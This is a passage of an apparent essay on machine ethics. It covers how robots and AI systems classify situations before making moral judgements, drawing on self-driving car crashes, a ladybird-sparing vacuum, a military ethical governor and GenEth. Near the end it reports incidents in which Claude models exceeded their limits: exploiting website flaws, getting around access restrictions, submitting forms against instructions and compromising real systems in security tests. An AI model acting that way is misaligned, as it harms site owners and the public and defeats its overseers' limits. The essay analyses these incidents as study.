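# What a moral machine needs to know: classifying percepts and situations at design time

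## From sensor data to moral judgement

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computers and robots that can make moral decisions. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) introduced it to engineers as an emerging field, and much of the discussion since has been about which principles a machine should follow and how a programmer could write them down. These principles are about people, injuries, promises and consent, but a camera supplies brightness values and a microphone supplies changes in air pressure. A machine can act on a moral principle only after it has turned its sensor readings into a description that includes things like people and injuries.

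### A figure on the floor

Suppose a robot looks after an old man in his home, and its camera picks up a figure lying on the living room floor. The man may have collapsed, or he may be asleep or doing his physiotherapy exercises. If he has collapsed, the robot should get help quickly; otherwise, it should leave him alone. The designers may have given the robot an excellent rule, such as "get help when a person is in danger", but the camera supplies only pixels. The robot cannot apply the rule until it has classified what those pixels show.

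A percept is what a machine receives from its sensors or other inputs at a given moment, before any interpretation. A situation is the machine's description of its circumstances in terms it can reason with, such as "the man has collapsed". Classification means assigning a percept or a situation to a category, using either hand-written rules or a model trained on examples. Morally relevant features are the facts about a situation that bear on what the machine ought to do, such as a risk of injury or a broken promise.

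From percept to act, the robot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It receives a percept, the grid of pixels in which the figure appears.
2. It classifies the percept and so arrives at a situation: the man is asleep, exercising or collapsed.
3. It draws up candidate actions. It could carry on with its rounds, speak to the man, move closer for a better look, ring his daughter or call an ambulance.
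4. It predicts the outcome of each action, meaning the state of the world that would follow, including what happens to everyone the action affects.
5. It evaluates the options morally. Waking a sleeper is a small wrong, and abandoning a man who has collapsed is a grave one.
6. It acts.

Real machines seldom keep these steps separate and in order. A robot that moves closer gets a new percept and may repeat the steps, and a single trained network may combine several of them. The later steps still depend on the earlier ones. A robot that classifies a collapsed man as asleep will predict that he will wake up refreshed, judge correctly that nobody should disturb a sleeper, and leave him there.

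Diagrams in machine ethics usually show the later steps. Slavkovik's introductory lecture, *Machine ethics*, shows a problem and some morally relevant information going into a "moral decision algorithm" and a solution coming out. The decision has three parts: evaluation, which finds the factors that matter and rates each option on them; assessment, which sorts the options into right and wrong or otherwise makes them comparable; and choice. One example in the lecture is the option of censoring a historical document that shows a naked child. Evaluating that option involves both harm and fidelity, but a filter whose only category was "naked child" would leave out fidelity.

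Engineers who build fall detectors already face the home robot's problem. *OmniFall* (2025), a collection of fall videos with a common set of labels, separates "fallen" from "lying". A person is lying only after getting down on purpose, and is fallen once an uncontrolled descent has ended. The two can look the same in a still picture because the difference lies in how the person got there and what he intended. According to *OmniFall*, a detector that confuses them will either miss people who have fallen or raise constant false alarms where people routinely lie down, such as in bedrooms and yoga classes. *OmniFall* also reports that detecting the fallen state remained the weakest point in every training configuration tested.

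Other datasets categorize such scenes differently. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) labels bending and bending as exercise separately, so someone chose to make exercise its own category. In its laboratory study, *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) uses recordings from a thermal sensor of 32 by 24 pixels, so each percept is a grid of 768 temperatures. Of the 563 clips without a fall cut from recordings of staged falls, 335 show a person lying on the floor and getting up. These clips are hard for any system that treats a person on the floor as an emergency.

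The best-known rule in the field, the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, raises the same difficulty. It begins "A robot may not injure a human being". Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, argued that a machine could obey this clause only if it could perceive what a human being is, how a human being comes to be injured, and what is injurious. Greenberg added that the image-labelling software of the time took no account of moral concerns. It might label a knife and a toddler in the same picture without connecting the two. Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, returned to the question of how a machine in a human environment could recognise harm.

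### Design time and run time

Design time is when people specify, build, train and test a system, and run time is when the finished system operates. For the home robot, design time covers the choice of camera, the list of labels, the videos from which the robot learned them, and the decision, if anyone made it, to give exercise its own label. Run time is the afternoon in the living room, when the engineers are absent and the robot operates with the design they gave it, including any gaps they left.

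For a long time this division caused little trouble, for reasons Dennis and Slavkovik explained in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018). Industrial robots strong enough to hurt people worked in a segregated space that only trained staff could enter, and machines that shared space with the public, such as automatic pool cleaners, were too weak to do harm. AI software served one domain and one context at a time, so its developers could deal with ethical problems before release. By contrast, automated cars and assisted-living devices work among ordinary people and can harm them, and anyone can adapt off-the-shelf components to an unpredictable task in an unpredictable setting. Dennis and Slavkovik concluded that developers can no longer handle unethical behaviour entirely during development.

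The line between design time and run time is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. In *The fading boundary between development time and run time*, Ghezzi describes software that monitors its surroundings as it runs, infers that something has changed and updates its own models to match. A home robot that receives a new version every month returns to design time, in a sense, with each update. The distinction still matters, because when the man is on the floor the robot has to work with the categories it has at that moment.

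### Kinds of moral machine

How much a machine has to classify depends on what kind of moral machine it is. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a device that warns pilots when the ground is near or a cash machine that checks for funds before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent represents moral categories and reasons with them, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor wanted robot ethics to aim at explicit agents. His scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators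 in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Wendell Wallach, who worked on bioethics at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen distinguished two kinds of machine morality by what designers can foresee. Wallach explains in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that a machine has operational morality to the extent that its designers can predict all the situations it will meet and build it accordingly. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, meaning it must process moral considerations itself when it selects an action. A Yale Scientific article on Wallach's ideas illustrates operational morality with a robot that cares for the elderly. Its designers can foresee that a patient may refuse medication and plan for it.

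The two schemes roughly correspond, with Dennis and Slavkovik pairing implicit ethical agents with operational morality and explicit ones with functional morality. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, sharpen the contrast by asking whether the machine uses its own autonomy to make moral judgements. Dennis and Slavkovik think an implicit agent is clearly the better choice where it is sufficient, because engineers can evaluate its moral choices while they build it and give assurances about its behaviour. They regard explicit agency as the only option where the context is unpredictable or too complex.

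Designers give a machine moral reasoning because they cannot list the situations it will meet. Yet to reason with danger, consent and injury, the machine has to recognise all of these in places its designers never saw. A ground-proximity alarm, by contrast, needs only one category, "too close to the ground", and a height measurement settles whether it applies.

### Problems that arrive already described

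Most work in machine ethics assumes that the machine has already classified its situation. Allen and colleagues open their paper with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch where it will kill one. They then ask the reader to suppose that a driverless train "knew" there were five workers on one track and a child on the other. For an engineer, much of the difficulty is in getting the train to know this. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* also starts from the trolley, but later lists what a roboticist would want to know: which sensors and memory the machine needs, how it will combine its information into an adequate representation of each situation, and how it will recognise a challenge that calls for deliberation. It also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's complaint that in philosophers' thought experiments "the sun always shines,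 the batteries never go dead".

Moor's own defence of robot ethics shows how easy this step is to overlook. He argues that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and that an ethical robot could do likewise. But a chess program receives its position as pieces on squares, the same categories that the rules of chess use, whereas the home robot must work out from sensor data that a man has collapsed in the living room.

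The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a software module that blocks a military robot from using lethal force in breach of the laws of war. Arkin and his colleagues wrote that their research rests on a major assumption: that despite the fog of war, a machine can discriminate targets accurately and attach a measure of uncertainty to the result. Dennis and Slavkovik quote this statement and remark that researchers throughout the literature on machine ethics make a similar assumption but seldom state it. They assume that complex and sometimes highly nuanced information is already available to the ethical reasoner. Dennis and Slavkovik call the missing techniques for providing this information "ethical situation awareness" and count them as a key open area of research.

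The omission matters most when engineers try to prove that a machine will act ethically. Dennis and Slavkovik describe model checking, which verifies that a system follows a given code of ethics for each combination of information it might receive. The guarantee covers only the system's choices given that information. The home robot could pass the check and still leave a collapsed man on the floor, because the check would start from the robot's classification of him as "asleep".

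Tests of language models have a similar gap. Researchers often test moral reasoning with short written cases, or vignettes. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argued that whoever writes a vignette does much of the work of identifying what is morally relevant. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, chooses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save" and frames the story as a dilemma, so a reader can assume that whatever remains matters. The researchers ran two experiments comparing answers from six models with answers from members of the public. In each, nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 published vignettes, four of the six models did better than the public at identifying morally relevant features. On 12 new ones, which had no loaded language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, no model did significantly better and three did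 worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's log-odds score against the human answers fell from +0.14 to −0.35, which means judges would prefer its answer about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second.

This is weak evidence about today's machines. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well have closed the gap. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each vignette, which set a high bar, and they used GPT-4o, one of the models under test, to rewrite the new cases. The results are better evidence about the tests, since several models that looked superior on the usual material lost that advantage once they had to find the relevant facts themselves. Even the new vignettes were in English prose, so somebody had already turned people and events into words, whereas a home robot has to start from sensor data.

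The case therefore raises three questions before anyone has to choose between Kantian and utilitarian ethics. The first is who sets the categories into which the robot sorts what it sees, its designers in advance or the machine as it runs. The second is how to judge the outcomes of calling an ambulance and of leaving the man alone when the robot cannot tell whether he is asleep or has collapsed. The third is how much the robot should know. A microphone or the man's medical records might help it tell a nap from a stroke, but more information takes longer to process, and the man may have good reason to keep some of it private.

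## The argument that designers must settle the categories in advance

A robot might seem able to work out its own categories as it goes along. The argument that it can't, and that its designers have to do the sorting beforehand, runs as follows:

1. Moral judgements apply to a situation only under some description, such as "a man has collapsed".
2. A machine can use only those descriptions that it can compute from its inputs.
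3. At run time no person is present to describe the situation afresh if the machine's description is wrong or leaves something out.
4. So the designers settle, at design time, which descriptions the machine can use, and therefore which moral judgements it can make.

If this is right, a home robot whose designers never thought of physiotherapy cannot leave a man alone on the grounds that he is doing his exercises. At best, it will leave him alone for some other reason and be correct by chance.

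### Judgements need descriptions

The first premise is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which Cephalus suggests that justice consists of little more than telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks him to imagine that a friend who lent him a knife now wants it back to kill someone. Handing it over could be accurately described as returning a borrowed knife or as arming a would-be killer, and the two descriptions lead to opposite verdicts on the same act.

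Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, use this story to support a claim they take from Wittgenstein, that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A rule against harming people applies only once someone or something has counted an event as harm. A second rule defining harm would not solve the problem, because it would need interpreting too.

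The premise has limits. It applies only to machines that make moral judgements, which excludes a ground-proximity alarm because its designers made the judgement for it. A neural network that turns camera images straight into steering commands may also contain nothing recognisable as a description. But it can behave differently in two situations only if something inside it differs between them, and this weaker version of the premise is enough for the argument.

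### What a machine can compute

The second premise almost follows from what a computer is. A machine that starts in the same internal state and receives the same inputs in two situations will do the same thing in both. If it chooses at random, each possible action will be as likely in one situation as in the other. In *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, Lundgren (2021) used a thought experiment to show what this means for a machine with flawless moral reasoning.

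Suppose we know the correct fact-relative theory of ethics, which identifies the right act given all the morally relevant facts, and have built a machine that applies it perfectly. Three factors, A, B and C, can matter in any situation, but the machine can detect only A and B. It will treat two situations as the same if they differ morally because of C alone, and as different if they are morally equivalent but differ in A and B.

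Suppose the home robot ought to get help whenever at least two of three signs of danger are present: the man is on the floor (A), he does not answer (B), and he has hit his head (C). The robot cannot detect C.

| Day | On the floor (A) | Does not answer (B) | Has hit his head (C) | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | yes | no | get help |
| Tuesday | yes | no | yes | get help |
| Wednesday | yes | no | no | leave him alone |

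The robot should act the same way on Monday and Tuesday, even though it receives different inputs. It should act differently on Tuesday than on Wednesday, but its inputs on those two days are identical, so it will get one of them wrong.

The three signs can combine in eight ways, but the robot can distinguish only four cases. When A and B are both present or both absent, C does not affect the verdict. When exactly one of them is present, the verdict depends on C, so whichever act the robot chooses will be wrong for one of C's two values. The robot therefore goes wrong in at least two of the eight combinations. If all eight are equally likely, even the best robot of this kind makes a mistake a quarter of the time, and better moral reasoning cannot lower that rate.

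Lundgren's example comes from the debate over how self-driving cars should crash. A car must hit either a child or a grandmother. We stipulate that it should spare grandmothers over children, and children over all other adults. The car can't distinguish grandmothers from other adults, so it spares the child. This decision is right for the situation as the car classified it, but wrong for the actual situation.

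The demonstration needs two qualifications. Situations that differ in A and B but are morally equivalent will mislead the machine only if C makes up for the difference, as the blow to the head does on Tuesday. Otherwise a perfect reasoner would see that they were equivalent. The machine must also be unable to infer or find out the missing factor. A robot with a microphone and a loudspeaker could ask the man whether he had hit his head. But its designers would have had to give it the microphone and a reason to ask, which is close to Lundgren's own conclusion that choosing a machine's inputs is part of the ethics of its decisions. Extra inputs reduce privacy and add processing time, so designers can't solve the problem by adding every available sensor.

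Designers may not know exactly what their machine will be able to compute. Computer chips slow down when they get hot, and the philosopher Mihály Héder points out that a self-driving car may therefore have time for fewer calculations in hot conditions. It might recognise the same scene less well on a warm day than on a cool one.

### Who is there at run time

Héder (2020) states the third premise most forcefully, in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*. Automation removes the human driver, who is a moral agent at the scene. Héder concludes that if machine autonomy is to work, "every moral decision needs to happen design-time".

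Héder was partly criticizing the Moral Machine, an online survey hosted by the MIT Media Lab that has collected over 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should hit when it must hit someone. Héder accepts that the survey reveals something about people's moral preferences but doubts that it helps engineers. The survey presents engineers as choosing what a car will do in a well-defined situation, but they can't be certain what the car will do or whether it will represent the situation correctly. Héder calls this uncertainty the design-time knowledge gap.

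Part of the gap comes from the world outside the machine. If a car swerves to avoid a pedestrian, the pedestrian may jump the same way. People can also fool a neural network on purpose by putting stickers on road signs.

Problems can also come from the machine itself. Héder imagines two self-driving cars that are identical except that one is bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey one has more accidents because pedestrians don't see it as easily. The designers would have had no reason to treat the two as different machines, because the paint was outside the scope of their design. Training data also come disproportionately from early adopters, who can afford expensive cars and live where those cars are sold, so the probabilities a car learns may be badly wrong elsewhere.

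This leaves Héder with a difficulty. If designers must make all the moral decisions, and must make them before they know enough to do so, then nobody makes some of those decisions. When the car meets a situation that nobody imagined, its response reflects no one's judgement. I think the claim is more plausible if we take it to be about policies. A legislature that sets a speed limit has not judged each driver who will break it, and designers can likewise settle how a car should respond to pedestrians without considering every pedestrian.

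Héder's remedy is to test machines with people. We often feel that someone is reliable and safe to be around without being able to explain why, and Héder suggests finding out which machines feel similarly predictable to their users. This would take many rounds of testing with many variants, and Héder concedes that a machine might still do something unforeseen in a case nobody had tested.

Testing robots among the public would probably help, since people who live with a robot will notice things its designers missed. But these tests measure whether people can predict a machine, and a predictable machine can still be a bad one, such as a car that never gives way to jaywalkers. The tests also expose the public to whatever the designers have overlooked.

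### Three failures on the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified her in the seconds before the crash.

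The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, the record of where the object had been. So each time it relabelled the woman, it stopped using the evidence that she was walking across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
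|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane |

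The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much stopping distance the car lost while its software relabelled the pedestrian. The car needed about 42 metres to stop, braking within Uber's limits and ignoring any processing delay. It was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. The car could have stopped in time if the software had worked out where she was going when it first labelled her a bicycle.

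According to the NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road, not the software's design, as the probable cause of the crash. They listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software and claimed, Fortune (2019) reported, that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

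The second case took place in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. But its software had classified the collision as a side impact, Fortune (2024) reported, so the taxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. Cruise later acknowledged that the car had dragged her forward about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

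The Cruise car's sensors were working. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the cameras from the impact until the car stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, according to Roy (2024). Exponent also found that an attentive human driver would have been aware of the impact and would have investigated before driving on. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) lists three errors that kept the car from making an emergency stop: the software wrongly identified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position.

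The third case is a series of incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the behaviour with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December Waymo recalled its fleet for a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that sometimes made cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

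An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 bears on the third premise. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children, and its software sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

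So a person was available and got it wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but the software update does not seem to have solved the problem immediately. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA was examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

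The third premise is false as stated, because Uber had an operator in the car and Waymo had an assistant on call. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that designers can't count on a person to notice a bad description in time and replace it with a better one. In Austin, for example, the assistant was answering a question whose terms Waymo's software had already set.

### Missing categories and misapplied ones

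A machine may act badly because it has no category for what is in front of it, or because it has the right category but fails to apply it. Engineers would need to fix these failures in different ways. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the machine would have acted well had it applied its existing categories perfectly. If it would still have acted badly, it lacked a category it needed; otherwise, it misapplied one it had.

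Cruise's failure looks like misapplication. Software that had correctly recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian would presumably have kept the car where it was. The January incident in Austin also looks like misapplication, since the software had the category it needed but a human gave it the wrong answer. The Atlanta incident is harder to classify, because the car stopped, apparently in response to the bus, but did not stay stopped for as long as the law required.

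Uber's case involves both kinds of failure. The software had a category for pedestrians, and if it had consistently put the woman in that category, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross the road. But it assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB traced the failure to label her correctly to this same gap. Better training images might have helped the software label her, but allowing for jaywalkers required a change to the design.

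The distinction also limits what we can conclude from Lundgren's thought experiment. In that case, the machine misses factor C because it has no input that would reveal it. The woman's legs were visible to a camera on Cruise's car, but the car still failed to use that input. Good sensors are necessary, but someone must also make sure that the machine turns their readings into the right descriptions.

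### Can a machine learn its own categories?

One objection to the argument is that engineers no longer write most categories by hand. A neural network can learn from examples to tell a sleeping man from a collapsed one, using patterns that nobody could have written down. It may also learn distinctions that its designers have no name for.

But a network can only learn distinctions that its data contain. Lundgren points out that a learning algorithm, however ingenious, cannot predict that a woman is a grandmother without some information to base the prediction on. Someone has to choose the sensors that will supply that information and the examples the network will learn from. In supervised learning, where the examples are labeled with the correct answers, someone also has to choose the labels.

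Other systems learn by trial and error from a reward signal, but someone has to decide what to reward. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that we have to specify what "right" is before such a system can learn to do it. Roff mentions a Carnegie Mellon University drone that learned to fly by crashing more than 11,500 times. That works because everybody agrees that crashing is bad. Trial and error would not teach a car whom to hit in an unavoidable accident, because philosophers don't agree on the answer and nobody wants the car to learn by hitting people.

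Roff also describes a mathematical model that many engineers use for robots, the partially observed Markov decision process. The robot can't see the true state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each state on a list. In the home robot's case, the list might be "asleep", "exercising" and "collapsed". With each new observation, the robot multiplies the probability of each state by how well that state explains the observation. A state that isn't on the list has no probability to multiply, so the robot can't infer it from any observation. If the man is hiding from a burglar, the robot will become more and more confident in one of the three wrong answers. Adding "something else" to the list would help, but the robot would still need a way to choose an action in that case. Uber's software had such a label and treated everything under it as stationary.

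When a system learns its categories, its designers no longer draw every boundary themselves, and they may not expect where the boundaries end up. Roff thinks this weakens their responsibility for what the system does. I am less sure, since they still choose the sensors, the examples and the goal, and they choose to release a system that may surprise them.

### Describing new situations in words

Language models present a more serious challenge because they can compose descriptions that nobody prepared, rather than having to pick from a short list of labels. A model given images from the home robot's camera could write that the man seems to be hiding behind the sofa and looks frightened, even if no designer ever thought of burglars. For such a machine, the fourth step of the argument is wrong if it means that designers list the available descriptions.

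Some developers now rely on this ability. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models keeps a few absolute prohibitions but generally favours good judgement over strict rules, on the grounds that rules can't anticipate every situation. Badea and Artus had similarly proposed that machines should work from values such as honesty and interpret their instructions in light of those values. This makes sense if the problem is the rules, but a model must still recognise the situation it is in. It can have honesty as a value and still fail to recognise that it is addressing a real person.

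Badea and Artus distinguish two kinds of mistake, which helps in judging how well language models read their situations. A "mistake of intention" concerns what a machine should aim at or refrain from doing, and an "instrumental mistake" concerns the facts. If language models often misread their situations, we should find many instrumental mistakes.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, says that these included exploiting software flaws, submitting forms and getting around restrictions on public data. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model that could not finish its task as given worked around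 the restriction when it should have stopped. Most of these actions therefore look like mistakes of intention rather than of misreading.

A few of the cases do look like factual mistakes. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic interprets this as the model making up example content, without trying to deceive anyone. If so, it treated a live police form as an exercise. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in but did not mention submitting forms, so the model had to rely on its own judgement, which was wrong.

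Earlier incidents are clearer evidence of misreading. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. A later report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, said that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic attributed the connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). So the models acted on a false description given by the people who set up the tests.

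A model might in principle notice at run time, without help, that such a website was real and replace the description it had been given with a better one. The argument doesn't allow for that possibility, though these incidents suggest that designers can't yet depend on it.

### How much of the argument survives

The conclusion is almost right for a machine like Uber's test car, which had four labels and could not add a fifth. It is too strong for a machine that learns its categories, and false for one that can describe its surroundings in words.

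A machine can't tell two situations apart if it receives the same input in both, however large its vocabulary or sound its values. Designers decide what input it can receive, and they usually decide when it should look again or ask someone for help. A home robot with an excellent language model could explain the signs of a stroke in detail, but if its only sensor were a 768-pixel thermal camera, it couldn't see that one side of a man's face had dropped.

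## How existing systems classify morally relevant situations

Until recently, machines could not describe a room without being given the terms to use, so for most of the history of machine ethics, researchers had to choose those terms. Their systems differed mainly in how much the researchers specified by hand. Some researchers drew every branch of a decision tree. Others fixed the categories but let software learn how to weigh them, and some recent systems learn from more than a million examples. Few engineers would build the older systems today, but it is easy to see in them which decisions the researchers made and which they left to the software.

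### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles and spiders along with crumbs. Oliver Bendel designed one that spares some of these animals. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) sets out the robot's behaviour as an annotated decision tree, a branching series of questions with numbered comments that explain each branch.

The decision tree starts while the robot is vacuuming. The robot checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big the animal is. The suction can't harm an animal as large as a cat, but it could harm a ladybird, so the robot stops for a ladybird and alerts anyone at home, who can carry it outside. If the object isn't alive, the tree moves on to other factors. Bendel points out that a robot able to recognise what it is about to suck up could also save dropped jewellery or money.

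The robot has three ways to recognise a ladybird. A colour sensor detects red or yellow, a second system measures the size and spacing of the spots, and image recognition identifies the whole animal. Bendel wants to combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. But a ladybird on its back shows neither its colour nor its spots, so the robot would have to rely on image recognition alone.

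Bendel chose the categories and admits that the moral assumptions behind them are crude. He doesn't think everyone has to share them, because manufacturers could sell different versions, including one that spares other animals but sucks up spiders. The comments on the decision tree give economic and operational reasons as well as moral ones, and a manufacturer could print them in the manual so that buyers know in advance what the machine spares and why.

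Bendel uses the design to answer critics who say that moral machines are bound to fail because they need an ethics that everyone accepts. He argues that a household robot only has to do what its owner would do. That is plausible when the robot's actions affect insects, but less so when it looks after someone other than its owner.

The paper reports no tests because Bendel's university had only just advertised the prototype as a student project. There were therefore no figures for how many ladybirds the robot would miss or how often it would stop for pizza by mistake.

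### A veto on lethal force

Arkin's ethical governor has many more rules than LADYBIRD and uses them only to decide whether a military robot may use lethal force. Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype with US Army funding and ran it on a simulated drone. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out.

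The ethical governor, a system that can veto a drone's attacks, takes as input the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and a list of what the drone has perceived. Each perceived target comes with a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. One module turns this information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" or "the target is discriminated", which means that the drone has identified it with enough certainty. A second module checks these statements against prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. The governor vetoes an attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation requires the attack.

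An attack that passes both checks must still be proportionate. The software searches for the combination of weapon and release position that does the least harm to bystanders and buildings. It then uses a table that sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity.

In one simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The governor blocks the attack because the target is near a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The software finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allows the attack.

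The cemetery case shows how much the designers had already decided. The prohibition mentions historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, but not cemeteries, so someone had to classify the cemetery as a landmark before the drone took off. The prohibition also doesn't depend on whether people are mourning, so it would not have protected the soldiers if they had held the funeral in an open field.

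These simulations show that the logic works on correct statements, but not how often a drone over a real battlefield would produce them. The weapon statistics and the damage table were also hypothetical. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the system. Arkin later worked on robots that deal with people in ordinary life. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, starts from the lack of agreement on a correct moral theory and has the robot draw on cases from several ethical frameworks.

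### Weighing duties by degree

The governor treats a prohibition as either broken or not, but many ordinary decisions involve several duties that conflict to different degrees. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built software to learn how ethicists weigh such duties. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), they assume that ethicists agree about many particular cases even when they can't state the principle behind their verdicts. They think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

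GenEth describes an action by its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature gets a whole number for its degree, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature also has a corresponding duty to increase or reduce it. To compare two actions, the software subtracts one action's score on each duty from the other's. A principle then specifies which combinations of differences make one action preferable.

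One of the examples concerns a car that can take over from its driver. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car can tell because its navigation system is set for a hospital. The scores are as follows:

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference in favour of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | +1 | +2 |
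| Keep to the speed limit | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | −1 | +1 | +2 |

From this case and five others, GenEth learned a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

- It is at least 1 better at staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 better at preventing a collision.
- It is at least 1 better at preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 worse at preventing harm.
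- It is at most 1 worse on each of four duties: staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

Leaving the driver in control scores 2 higher on preventing harm, so it meets the third clause. Taking control scores 2 higher on the speed limit but 2 lower on preventing harm, so it fails the fourth clause. It also fails the other clauses, so the car should leave the driver in control.

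If the navigation system is off, the car has no evidence of an emergency and both harm scores are 0. Taking control is still 2 better on the speed limit and is no longer worse on harm. It meets the fourth clause, and leaving the driver in control now meets none, so the car takes over. A father who knows the way to the hospital would lose control of his car while his daughter bled in the back seat. A visitor speeding to arrive before visiting hours end would keep control if he had typed in the address. The principle may be sensible, but the result depends on whether a hospital address is good evidence of an emergency.

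### Where the scores and the principle come from

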